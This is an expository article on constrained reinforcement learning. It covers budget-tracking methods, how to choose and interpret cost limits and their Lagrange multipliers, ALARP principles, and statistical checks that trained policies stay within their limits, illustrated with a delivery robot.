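Suppose the delivery robot has 25 units of charge for the day. Route A needs 40, so the rule blocks it. Route B needs 10, so the robot can make two deliveries and then has to wait with 5 units left. Because the state includes the balance, the robot can also learn to save charge for a better-paid delivery in the afternoon.

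Having a free action, such as waiting, does not ensure that the robot can get home. If each trip along B takes 5 units out and 5 back, a robot with 7 units has enough to leave but not to return. It can stop in the street without exceeding the budget, as long as waiting uses none of it. If its computer draws power while it waits, it may end up with no permitted action. The designer can avoid both problems by blocking any action unless the remaining budget covers both that action and the route home that uses the fewest units.

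#### Sauté RL

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou used a running account for maintenance budgets in 2020. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2005 control theory paper and makes it a general tool for deep reinforcement learning. The method changes the environment instead of the learning algorithm, so it works with almost any algorithm.

Sauté RL lets the agent exceed its budget but then imposes a large penalty on every later step. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected total would have to stay within budget with probability 1. In practice, the penalty must be finite, so this guarantee holds only approximately. In a test on balancing a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced extra overruns, probably because of numerical problems. Sootla and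 colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent violations during training.

The update rule for the remaining budget also shows why discounting is wrong for a battery. If costs have a discount factor γ, the rule becomes:

b next step = (b now − cost) / γ

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that incurs no cost for 100 steps has its remaining budget grow from 25 to about 68. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, so the remaining budget changes only when the robot incurs a cost.

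On a simple pendulum task, the budget-aware agent stayed within budget in every test episode, while methods that limit average cost exceeded it in some. On the double pendulum, removing the remaining budget from the state made the agent too cautious, so it left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. In Safety Gym, a few episodes went over budget, and Tetteh and Fleming's later navigation tests of budget-aware agents were much less encouraging.

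Putting the remaining budget in the state also lets an operator change the limit without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, then ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. Advertising systems need this flexibility because each advertiser sets its own budget. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presents a different method, which generates whole plans that fit the current budget. In theory, every run stays within budget if enough of the recorded runs used for training did, but the theory is exact only when actions have predictable results.

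#### Refuelling and anytime constraints

A limit on net consumption doesn't stop a fuel tank or a rechargeable battery from running out partway. If a trip requires a van with a 50-litre tank to burn 60 litres and take on 30, its net use is only 30 litres, but it can't reach the filling station if getting there takes 55.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. For a van with a limited fuel supply, burning fuel is a positive cost and refuelling is a negative one. The designer must also stop the total from falling below zero, or the van could "store" more fuel than its tank holds.

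Their method blocks an action unless it is certain to keep the total within budget. They prove that the best resulting policy meets the constraint and earns as much reward as any policy that does. It also never needs to randomise, unlike the best policy under a limit on the average total. But a policy has to take into account how much of the budget has been used, because one that ignores this must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. As with the robot in the street, an action that fits the remaining budget can still leave the agent with no sure way to stay within it. This can't happen if an action that uses none of the budget is always available. Otherwise the planner has to look ahead and rule out actions that lead to such situations.

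The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the maximum cost of each action. Finding the best policy under a hard budget includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. It is therefore NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard.

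In practice, the difficulty depends on how finely the agent measures its spending. A battery of 25 units has 26 possible balances if the agent counts in whole units, but 25,001 if it counts in thousandths. McMahan and Zhu also give faster methods that round costs and may exceed the budget by a small, chosen amount. That may be fine for a travel budget, but a 50-litre tank can't supply more than 50 litres, so the designer would have to enter a lower limit, such as 49 litres. The agent could then miss a delivery whose only route takes 49.5 litres.

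### When the cost depends on chance

Keeping an exact account of the remaining budget is harder when an action's later costs are random. Suppose the robot may spend only 10 more seconds near people and must cross a square to reach its customer. Half the time the square is empty and crossing it adds no time near people, and half the time it is crowded and crossing adds 20 seconds. The expected cost of 10 seconds is within the limit, but a robot that sets out and finds the square crowded can't cross without exceeding it.

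Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, deal with this by adjusting the remaining budget for luck. They first estimate the lowest expected future cost from each state and allow only actions whose lowest expected cost fits the remaining budget. After each step, they set:

new budget = V(new state) + (old budget − Q(old state, action)) / γ

V is the lowest expected cost from the new state onwards. Q is the lowest expected cost from the old state if the agent takes that action, including the action's own cost. In the example, without discounting, the robot's budget becomes 20 seconds if the square is crowded and 0 if it is empty. The robot can cross in both cases, and its average cost is still 10 seconds.

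If the estimates are correct and some policy can meet the limit, this rule keeps the expected discounted cost within the limit. Individual runs can still exceed it, since the robot sometimes spends 20 seconds near people. That may be acceptable for exposure, but a battery can't supply extra charge for an unlucky run. When nothing is random, the rule is the same as keeping an exact account.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 benchmark tasks, training it only on recorded data. On one navigation task, average cost was 79% of the limit, but the standard deviation was more than twice the limit, so some results were far above it. They also trained it on records of real voyages to steer ships through the Singapore Strait. It succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the next best method, and came close to other vessels slightly less often than the recorded ships did. Another method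 stayed clear of other vessels most often but never succeeded.

*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a remaining budget to train robot hands. At some steps, the hand can follow either an older policy trained on recorded data or a new one that is still learning. The algorithm estimates the future cost of each choice and compares it with the remaining budget. If both estimates exceed the budget, it picks the lower one, so the total cost can still exceed the limit. If the chosen policy's estimate is within the budget, the cost so far plus the expected future cost is at most the limit plus the estimation error, assuming that the new policy takes over afterwards and doesn't change.

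### From a remaining budget to a limit on each step

An agent may also need to avoid spending its whole budget at once. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to set the limit for the next step. It lowers that limit when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the agent proposes an action above the limit, a filter replaces it with a safer one.

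With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the per-step limit starts at 0.025. If the agent has incurred no cost by step 900, the limit rises to 0.25. This rising limit works for a cost that can take small values, such as a score for how close other cars are. With an indicator cost, which is either 0 or 1, it is almost as restrictive as a fixed per-step limit, since the robot couldn't go near anyone until about the last 25 steps.

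The guarantee depends on the filter estimating costs correctly and always having a safe enough action to fall back on, which it may not have if, for example, a car is already skidding. When both conditions hold, the total cost can't exceed the budget, because the limit on each step is never more than what remains.

In four simulated driving environments, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same driving policy without a filter, so the result shows that filtering helps, but not how much of the improvement came from tracking the budget.

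#### Resource budgets and safety limits together

Many systems have both a resource that can run out and a condition to avoid. Mguni and colleagues use different methods for the two. For resources, they include each remaining budget in the state and block any action that would exceed it. They prove that the agent never exceeds a budget, assuming that it knows each action's cost and that doing nothing is always permitted and has zero cost.

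Designers can add a "shield" that simulates a few steps ahead and rejects any action that seems to lead to a prohibited state. The shield protects the agent only over those steps, and only as well as the simulation predicts them.

In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, their full method kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9% of the time and never let it fall too low. The next best method was 21.5 percentage points behind. All the methods used the same shield, so the gap comes from other parts of the design, such as separating the choice of when to act from the choice of dose.

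In the diabetes example, withholding insulin uses none of the budget, but it may be the most dangerous action available if the patient's glucose is already high. The designer then needs to keep some insulin in reserve, just as the delivery robot needs enough charge to get home.

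## Setting the limit and reading its price

So far, the delivery robot's limit has been 25. In practice, somebody has to choose that number, and Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often set it arbitrarily. An operator can do better, but where to look for a suitable number depends on whether the cost is a resource or a risk.

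### Sources for the number

| Source | Suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capacity | Resources, and parts that break at a known load | How much harm is acceptable |
| Law or technical standard | Both | Whether the operator could easily do better |
| Record of the person or system being replaced | Mostly risks | Whether the old level was acceptable |
| Money value placed on harm | Risks, if people accept the value | Who bears the harm |
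| Trial sweep over many limits | Mostly resources | What anyone ought to accept |

A limit is easiest to defend when it comes from physical capacity. A shop can't sell stock it doesn't have, and a computer cluster can't run more jobs than its processors allow. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists both pricing with limited supply and cluster scheduling among the uses of constraints. Rated capacity may still overstate the real limit, since a 25-unit battery that has lost a tenth of its capacity holds only 22.5. Physical capacity doesn't give a useful limit on a robot's time near pedestrians, because the robot could spend the whole trip near them.

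A designer who takes a limit from the law has to copy its conditions as well as the number. British limits on hazardous substances in workplace air, for example, apply to a concentration averaged over a stated period. If the designer copies the figure but averages over a longer period, the constraint will permit peaks that the law forbids.

For a risk that no standard covers, the only source for a limit may be the record of whoever did the job before. If bicycle couriers spent an average of 18 seconds near pedestrians on each delivery, the operator of a delivery robot can require it to do no worse. The comparison is fair only if the robot works the same streets at the same hours. Rare harms also leave too few cases to estimate their rate precisely. Two injuries in 100,000 deliveries are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. The record may also reflect more risk than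 people should have tolerated.

Some training methods also need such a record to establish the cost of a starting policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the agent starts with a policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit, because otherwise the agent would struggle to comply early in training. An operator who sets the limit at exactly 18 seconds can't use the couriers' routine as that policy, because its expected cost isn't below the limit.

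In a trial sweep, the designer trains agents at many settings and plots reward against cost. Spoor and colleagues did this for eight simulated tasks, using 25 fixed penalty weights on each and repeating every run ten times. On a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, reward dropped steeply when the cost fell below about 20 and rose little when the cost went above it. If the cost were electricity, 20 would be a sensible amount to buy. If it were time near people, the curve would show how much reward is lost by cutting each second, but not how many seconds the people nearby should have to accept. Sweeps also take a lot of computing. Including some comparisons of training methods, the study took 2,480 runs, or about 148 days on a 16-core computer.

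To set a limit using a money value for harm, the operator also needs to know how much each extra unit of cost earns. The operator can then work out when to stop loosening the limit.

### Benchmark limits are conventions

Limits from published experiments can be poor guides for a real application, because some were chosen to compare algorithms. A limit of 25 is very common. Tetteh and Fleming set it on both their navigation and their running tasks, and it was among the limits Spoor and colleagues tested on all eight of theirs. Yet Spoor and colleagues don't recommend 25 for any of the eight. They picked their recommended limits from steep and flat parts of each curve, so that a comparison of algorithms would cover both. For three of the four running tasks they recommend 5 and 400, and for the fourth 5, 200 and 400. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a limit of 400 lets the robot break its speed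 threshold 40% of the time, which is useful for telling algorithms apart but unsuitable as an actual speed limit.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when every task gets the same number. In their main experiments they had fitted the limits to the tasks, and they then repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 throughout. These are the average returns of a standard algorithm that had access to the true cost:

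| Task | Fitted limit | Return at fitted limit | Return at limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Running, Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Running, Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Reaching goals | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

On the last two tasks, returns fell by 62% and 71%, which Li and colleagues describe as a collapse to near zero. The methods they wanted to compare became hard to tell apart. On the running tasks, quadrupling the limit raised returns by 7% at most. They conclude that a uniform limit can be too loose to matter on easy tasks and so tight that hard ones become infeasible. "Infeasible" is a little strong, since the algorithm in the table kept its average cost under 20 on both hard tasks, though it accomplished very little.

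Setting limits by task difficulty is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it would be an odd way to protect people. The button task has twice the limit of the goal task because it is harder, not because hitting things matters less there.

The limit of 25 is a count of simulator steps for a simulated robot among simulated hazards, and it was chosen so that researchers could compare their results. In a real warehouse, a company's robot may act at a different rate, and its hazards may be forklifts. The number is therefore no basis for the company's own limit, which has to come from capacity, law, records or a value for harm.

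### The multiplier as a price

Whatever limit the operator chooses, it has a price. At a limit of 25, the delivery robot takes route A on half its trips and earns an average of 80. If the operator raises the limit to 26, the robot can take A on 53.3% of trips and earn 81.33. The extra unit is worth 1.33 points of reward, which is the Lagrange multiplier:

λ = (100 − 60) / (40 − 10) = 1.33 reward per unit of cost

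The price is the same at any limit between 10 and 40. Above 40 it is zero, because the robot already takes A every time and raising the limit further gains nothing. Below 10 there is no price, because no policy can meet the limit.

With more routes, the price depends on where the limit is set. Suppose the robot can also take route C, which earns 85 points at a cost of 20. Moving from B to C gains 25 points for 10 units of cost, or 2.5 per unit. Moving from C to A gains 15 points for 20 units, or 0.75 per unit. The robot uses its first units of allowance where they gain the most points, so the price falls as the limit loosens.

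A money value for harm can help set the limit. If each unit of cost does harm worth 1 point, loosening the limit is worthwhile only until it reaches 20. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, derives the general rule that a constraint is best relaxed to the point where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost the user has assigned to relaxing it.

#### What the price means

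Under a resource reading, the price is what one more unit of the resource is worth. If the cost in the two-route example is electricity, the limit applies to the fleet's average, and a point of reward is worth 10 cents, then an extra unit per trip is worth about 13 cents. The operator should buy more if the supplier charges 8 cents a unit, but at 20 cents the robots are using electricity that costs more than it earns.

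Under a risk reading, the same 1.33 is the reward that the operator gives up to avoid one more unit of harm. Suppose the cost is seconds near people, with one contact per 10,000 seconds as before. The price is then about 13,300 points, or $1,330, per contact avoided. If one contact in 1,000 causes a serious injury, that is about $1.3 million per serious injury avoided, ignoring milder injuries. This figure follows from the limit and the two routes. Nobody chose it, but the operator is acting on it, and someone should be willing to defend it to the people on the pavement.

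The price can also differ between places with the same limit. Suppose a second depot has the same two routes, except that A earns 300. Its price is (300 − 60) / 30, or 8 points per unit. If the cost is electricity, the company should shift some of the allowance from the first depot to the second, since each unit moved gains 6.67 points. If the cost is time near people, the same shift leaves total exposure unchanged but moves some of it from the first neighbourhood to the second. The gain in points can't settle whether that is fair.

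### When a trained multiplier is not the price

We can calculate the figure of 1.33 because we know both routes exactly. A training algorithm instead adjusts its multiplier as it learns. The multiplier's final value is the price only if training has settled on a policy close to the best one and the software has kept reward and cost in their original units.

Reward and cost have often been rescaled, so the multiplier no longer gives the exchange rate in their original units. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost so that, at a multiplier of 1, reward and cost affect the policy equally. The true exchange rate is then λ × β, where β is the ratio of the two effects before rescaling, and β changes during training. If λ is 2 and β is 0.05, the true rate is 0.1 points of reward per unit of cost, not 2. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that act on images and written instructions, normalises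 reward and cost separately before combining them. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation between runs is 20 points for reward and 5 units for cost, a multiplier of 1 then stands for 4 points per unit.

A very large multiplier may just mean that the agent can't meet the limit. If the delivery robot's limit were 5, the multiplier would climb for as long as training ran, because even route B has a cost of 10. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for self-driving cars, learns a multiplier for each situation. It treats zero as safe, a finite value as on the boundary, and anything above a set threshold as infinite, meaning that the constraint can't be met. In *EigenSafe* (2025), a single multiplier grew during training until it was large enough to enforce the safety constraints. Because it only had to be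 large enough, its final size doesn't measure the value placed on safety.

The price per unit is also unreliable when the limit has to hold on every trip. With a battery of 25 units, the robot can only take route B. The 26th through 39th units of capacity add nothing, and the 40th adds 40 points by letting the robot take route A. An operator deciding whether to buy a bigger battery should compare the points the robot can earn with each battery and ignore the price per unit.

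Training at two average limits and dividing the difference in reward by the difference in cost gives a more reliable estimate of the reward lost for each unit of cost avoided. On the goal-reaching task, Spoor and colleagues' automatically adjusted agents earned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06 and 22.83 at a cost of 25.52, or about 0.98 points per unsafe step. The calculation fails on the circling task, where reward was slightly lower at the looser limit and varied between runs at that limit by far more than the difference in reward between the two limits.

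Even a clean slope may reflect the training more than the task. For a simulated hopping robot, reward rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then faster again. The best possible policies can't produce that shape under a limit on average cost, because choosing at random before each episode between a policy from the start of the slow stretch and one from beyond its end would earn more than the policies in between.

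### Spending a risk limit in full

When the price is above zero, allowing one more unit of harm would earn more reward, so the agent will use all the harm the limit allows. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for the usual limit on average cost in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, then every best policy under the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit d.

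The two-route example shows how the proof works. Suppose the robot takes A on 40% of trips, for a cost of 22 and a reward of 76. The cost is 3 below the limit of 25, so the robot can mix in a little more of the policy that always takes A and earn more reward without exceeding the limit. The same step improves any policy whose cost is below the limit, so no such policy can be the best.

Fan and colleagues build an algorithm on this result. When cost is below the limit, the algorithm is designed to raise it. Its implied multiplier can turn negative in the process, which amounts to rewarding the agent for incurring cost. They also propose measuring success by the distance between the average cost and the limit, where smaller is better. On the one navigation task they tested, their agent stayed near the limit and obtained more reward than two competing methods, whose costs settled well below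 it.

The proposed measure scores a robot by how far its average is from the limit, whether above or below. If the limit is 25 seconds near pedestrians, a robot that averages 15 seconds gets the same score as one that averages 35. Penalizing underuse is good management for a fleet's electricity allowance, but for time near pedestrians it treats harm as an allowance that the robot should use up.

Safety improvements are lost in the same way. Suppose a better sensor lets the robot cut its time near people on route A from 40 seconds to 30. The robot can now take A on three trips in four, and its average reward rises from 80 to 90. Its average time near people is still 25 seconds, so the whole benefit of the sensor goes to the operator rather than to pedestrians.

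Calling 25 the acceptable amount justifies using all of it only for harms with the saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe, such as exceeding a speed threshold with a generous margin built in. It doesn't justify this for contacts with people, which have no such point.

### As low as reasonably practicable

People in industrial safety have long answered this objection by treating a limit on risk as a ceiling rather than a target. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual scheme in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Risks above an upper boundary are unacceptable, and those below a lower one are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

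In Britain, this is close to a general legal duty, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces in workplaces. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its inspectors, takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit. HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when an employer has done enough.

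How far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate is a matter of judgement. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis says that HSE has no formula for this, but it records rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, costs can be up to 3 times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

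#### Writing it as a constrained problem

As with the cap on radiation doses, a designer can keep the limit and also charge for harm below it:

maximise E[R] − k × v × E[C] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R and C are the total reward and cost of an episode, v is the value of avoiding one unit of harm, in units of reward, and k is the disproportion factor. The agent now gives up reward to reduce harm until avoiding one more unit of harm would take more than k × v of reward.

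Suppose the operator values a second near people at 1 point and uses a factor of 3. Switching from route A to route B loses only 1.33 points for each second near people it avoids, so the robot always takes B and averages 10 seconds, well inside the limit. With the new sensor, switching avoids less time near people and loses 2 points per second avoided. The robot still takes B because 2 is less than 3.

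The limit matters when the operator's stated value is too low. With half a point per second and a factor of 2, the charge is 1 point, and with that charge alone the robot would take A every time and average 40 seconds. The limit holds the average to 25 seconds, and its multiplier is 0.33. The multiplier is the part of the price that the stated value doesn't account for, and it is a reason to ask whether the value or the limit is wrong.

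To include the broadly acceptable region, the designer can penalize only average cost above a lower threshold. The boundaries have to come from outside the model. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) is widely used in industry, but a boundary for one industry may not suit another, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

Two other formulations are similar. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a minimum reward and reduces cost as far as that allows. If the delivery robot must earn at least 70, it takes A on a quarter of its trips and averages 17.5 seconds near people. This suits an operator who knows what level of service is good enough. But the robot stops reducing risk once its reward falls to the minimum, even if a further reduction would sacrifice little reward. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision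 Processes* (2020) describes an agent that first finds the lowest achievable risk, then the best payoff among the policies that achieve it. That makes sense as a fallback when no policy can meet the limit. As a general rule it goes further than ALARP, because the agent would give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk, even when the harm is as minor as a bruised knee.

An employer can't meet the legal duty by applying these formulas alone. HSE says a cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument for an ALARP decision or justify falling short of established good practice. In most cases, its inspectors start by comparing an employer's precautions with that practice. Many of those precautions are also outside the agent's control. The robot can choose a quieter route, but only the operator can fit a softer bumper, lower its top speed or buy the better sensor.

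## Checking that a trained system keeps to the limit

After an operator sets a limit, someone has to check whether the trained robot keeps to it. The checks go in this order because a mistake in an early one undermines the later ones.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Convert the reported cost to a real unit, without discounting | Nobody can say what one unit of cost is |
| Test the finished policy separately | The only costs on record come from training |
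| Count the test episodes | The upper bound on the failure rate is above the limit, even if the measured rate is below it |
| Compare predicted costs with measured ones | The model predicts no cost on steps where harm happened |
| Read the assumptions behind any guarantee | Nobody has checked them on the real system |
| Test again when conditions change | All the evidence is older than the change |

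### Back to real units

Suppose a supplier reports that a robot's average cost is 24 per trip, against a limit of 25. If each step near a pedestrian costs 1 and the robot takes ten steps a second, it spends an average of 2.4 seconds per trip near pedestrians. At one contact per 10,000 seconds near pedestrians, a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a year would touch someone about 12 times a year. An operator can more easily judge whether 12 contacts a year is acceptable than whether a cost of 24 is.

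The conversion requires an undiscounted total, since a discounted one also depends on when the costs occurred. A relative score isn't enough either. The summary tables in the study by Ray and colleagues divide each agent's cost by that of an agent with no constraint. A score of 0.245 means roughly a quarter as many unsafe steps as the unconstrained agent, but the reader has to look elsewhere for the actual number.

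### Costs during training

An agent that learns in a simulator can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. If it learns on real streets, those crashes matter as much as later ones. Ray and colleagues propose measuring them with a cost rate:

cost rate = total cost over all of training / total number of training steps

If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, a run that meets the limit on average over training has a cost rate of at most 0.025 per step. Many of the runs lasted 10 million steps, so even a compliant run could include 250,000 unsafe steps.

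"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures safety during training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. It counts all costs, not just the excess over the limit, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. The paper concedes that a long run can average away a bad start, and that a run with wild swings can have the same rate as a steady one. For example, suppose a robot's training trips last 1,000 steps each and the limit is a cost of 25 per trip, or 0.025 per step. If its first 1,000 trips cost 100 each and its next 9,000 cost 10 each, its cost rate is 0.019, which is under the limit even though the robot spent 1,000 trips at four times the limit. For a resource, the total is more useful than the rate, since all of it has to be supplied.

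### Testing the finished policy

Costs measured during training are a poor guide to the finished policy, because the policy keeps changing. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents with a cost limit of 25 on one simulated robot. The cost was 83 after 800,000 steps and 17.4 after a million. The second figure is an average over the last 5,000 steps of three training runs, with no separate test afterwards, so it is weak evidence that the final policies keep to the limit.

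*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a better procedure. It trains each method ten times, chooses one saved version from each run using ten-episode tests, and then tests each chosen version on 1,000 further episodes. It reports the share of safe episodes and the largest violation as well as averages.

The further episodes matter because choosing a policy by its test results makes it look safer than it is. If an engineer tests 20 versions that are all slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

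A claim about a training method also needs several training runs. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods, tests how many are needed. The 95% margin of error on the final score was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 did, because the first few happened to agree. An operator who will use only one policy can test that policy instead, but can't assume that retraining will produce another like it.

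### How many episodes support the claim

If a robot makes n independent trips without touching anyone, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk of contact per trip is about 3/n. This is because a robot with risk p per trip has a chance (1 − p)ⁿ of making n trips without a contact, and that chance is 5% when p is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

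| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A robot has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one contact in 2,000 trips, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a contact. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

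The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. The paper also applies the rule to subgroups. If 150 of the robot's 3,000 clean trips went past the school, the upper bound for those trips is about 2%, compared with 0.1% for all trips.

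The strength of the evidence also depends on how reliably the test detects harm. If the robot's bumper detects only half of all contacts, 3,000 trips without a recorded contact rule out a true contact rate above about 1 in 500, rather than 1 in 1,000.

#### When the robot fails sometimes

A measured failure rate below the limit may not be enough to show that a policy keeps to it. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies as an outside buyer would, by watching their behavior without looking at their code. They ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each setting and accepted a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes, but they rejected it because its bound was 5.10%. They had widened the bounds so that all of them would hold at once across many settings. A single test at the same 90% confidence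 would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

In one study, an episode counted as a failure if the agent didn't complete its task or if it exceeded the cost limit. This prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing. Bagci and colleagues describe the same problem with a planner that always stands down and so has a perfect safety record. But the combined failure rate counts an undelivered parcel the same as an injury, so an operator also needs separate rates for incomplete tasks and exceeded limits.

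A limit on average cost needs a different calculation, which depends on how much trips vary. Suppose 100 test trips average 22 seconds near people, with a standard deviation of 30. The 95% upper bound on the true average is roughly 27, which is above the limit of 25. With the same results over 400 trips, it would be about 24.5. This approximation can fail if the sample misses a few trips with very high costs. Bounds that hold for any distribution are safer but can be too loose to be useful. In one test by GS and colleagues, the measured average reward was about 22, but the guarantee was only −278.

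#### Deaths on the road

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system has a lower rate, a company would need about 272 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take more than five years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the company would need about 431 million miles in total.

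The agency's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance without a death to about 303 million miles. A major change to the driving software would restart the count, unless the company could show that the old miles were still relevant.

### Why resources are easier to check

Every trip gives a measurement of resource use. If the robot's meter reads between 9.6 and 10.4 units on each of 20 trips along route B, the operator has a good estimate of average consumption. But 20 trips without a contact are consistent with a chance of contact as high as 14% per trip.

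The operator can also use the meter to enforce a limit while the robot runs. In their work on planning air strikes, Bagci and colleagues make a related distinction between limits that a planner can check before the mission and violation rates that only trials can establish.

Checking a resource limit still takes some inference when the limit has to hold on every trip. Results from twenty mild days are little evidence of how the robot will do on a freezing morning, when the battery holds less charge. The operator can test the robot in the cold, but should not arrange collisions to find out how often they happen. For rare harm, the operator can instead observe a very large number of trips or track something more common, such as time near people, whose link to injuries has been measured.

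### A cost model that never saw the event

Some training methods learn a simulator from recorded experience and then train the agent mostly inside it. The agent responds to the costs that this model predicts, which may differ from the real ones. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with one decision and a limit of zero:

| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
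| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The harmful event was too rare to appear in the model's data, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. With a Lagrange multiplier of λ, the agent values the unsafe action at 1 − λ × 0 = 1 and the safe action at 0, and it chooses the unsafe one. Because the measured cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm keeps raising λ without end, but the agent never changes its choice because λ is still multiplied by a predicted cost of zero.

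A multiplier that keeps growing can also mean that no policy meets the limit, but here the safe action meets it. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by checking what the model predicted on the steps where harm happened. If the algorithm adjusted λ using predicted cost, λ would not grow and the engineer would get no warning, because the predicted cost would stay at zero.

Smaller errors are common. In 17 of 18 runs, the model underestimated the cost the agents incurred, by about a third in the two settings for which Shmueli and Shperberg give averages. With an error that size, an agent predicted to spend 20 seconds near people would spend about 30. Adjusting λ using measured cost can correct this kind of error if training stabilizes and the model still predicts which actions cost more.

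### Guarantees with a stated confidence

A requirement that at least 85% of episodes be safe does not specify how confident the tester must be that the system meets it. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) set the required safe share and the required confidence separately in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, using a method that first appeared in 2020. In one experiment, they required a safe share of at least 85% and a confidence of at least 98%.

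The method first treats every possible share of safe episodes as equally likely. After s safe episodes and v violations, the true share has a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the confidence is the probability that this share is above 85%. With no violations, 24 episodes are enough to reach 98% confidence.

During training, the algorithm works only on reducing cost until confidence that the policy meets the requirement is high enough, then gives reward more weight. That confidence is based on results from many versions of the policy, so Belzner and Wirsing also froze the policy after every 1,000 training episodes and tested it on up to 1,000 new episodes. They acknowledge that training can still produce policies that violate the requirement.

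Other guarantees cover the training period itself. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers many possible models of how the system behaves and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below a tightened limit in all of them. The proof assumes that random disturbances are normally distributed, that the designer knows a bound on the initial model's error, and that at least one starting policy is safe under every model the bound allows. If the bound is wrong, the real system may not behave like any of the models considered.

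The researchers also tested the idea on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. But the proof doesn't cover the group of neural networks used in this version, so the result is evidence from three training runs, not a guarantee.

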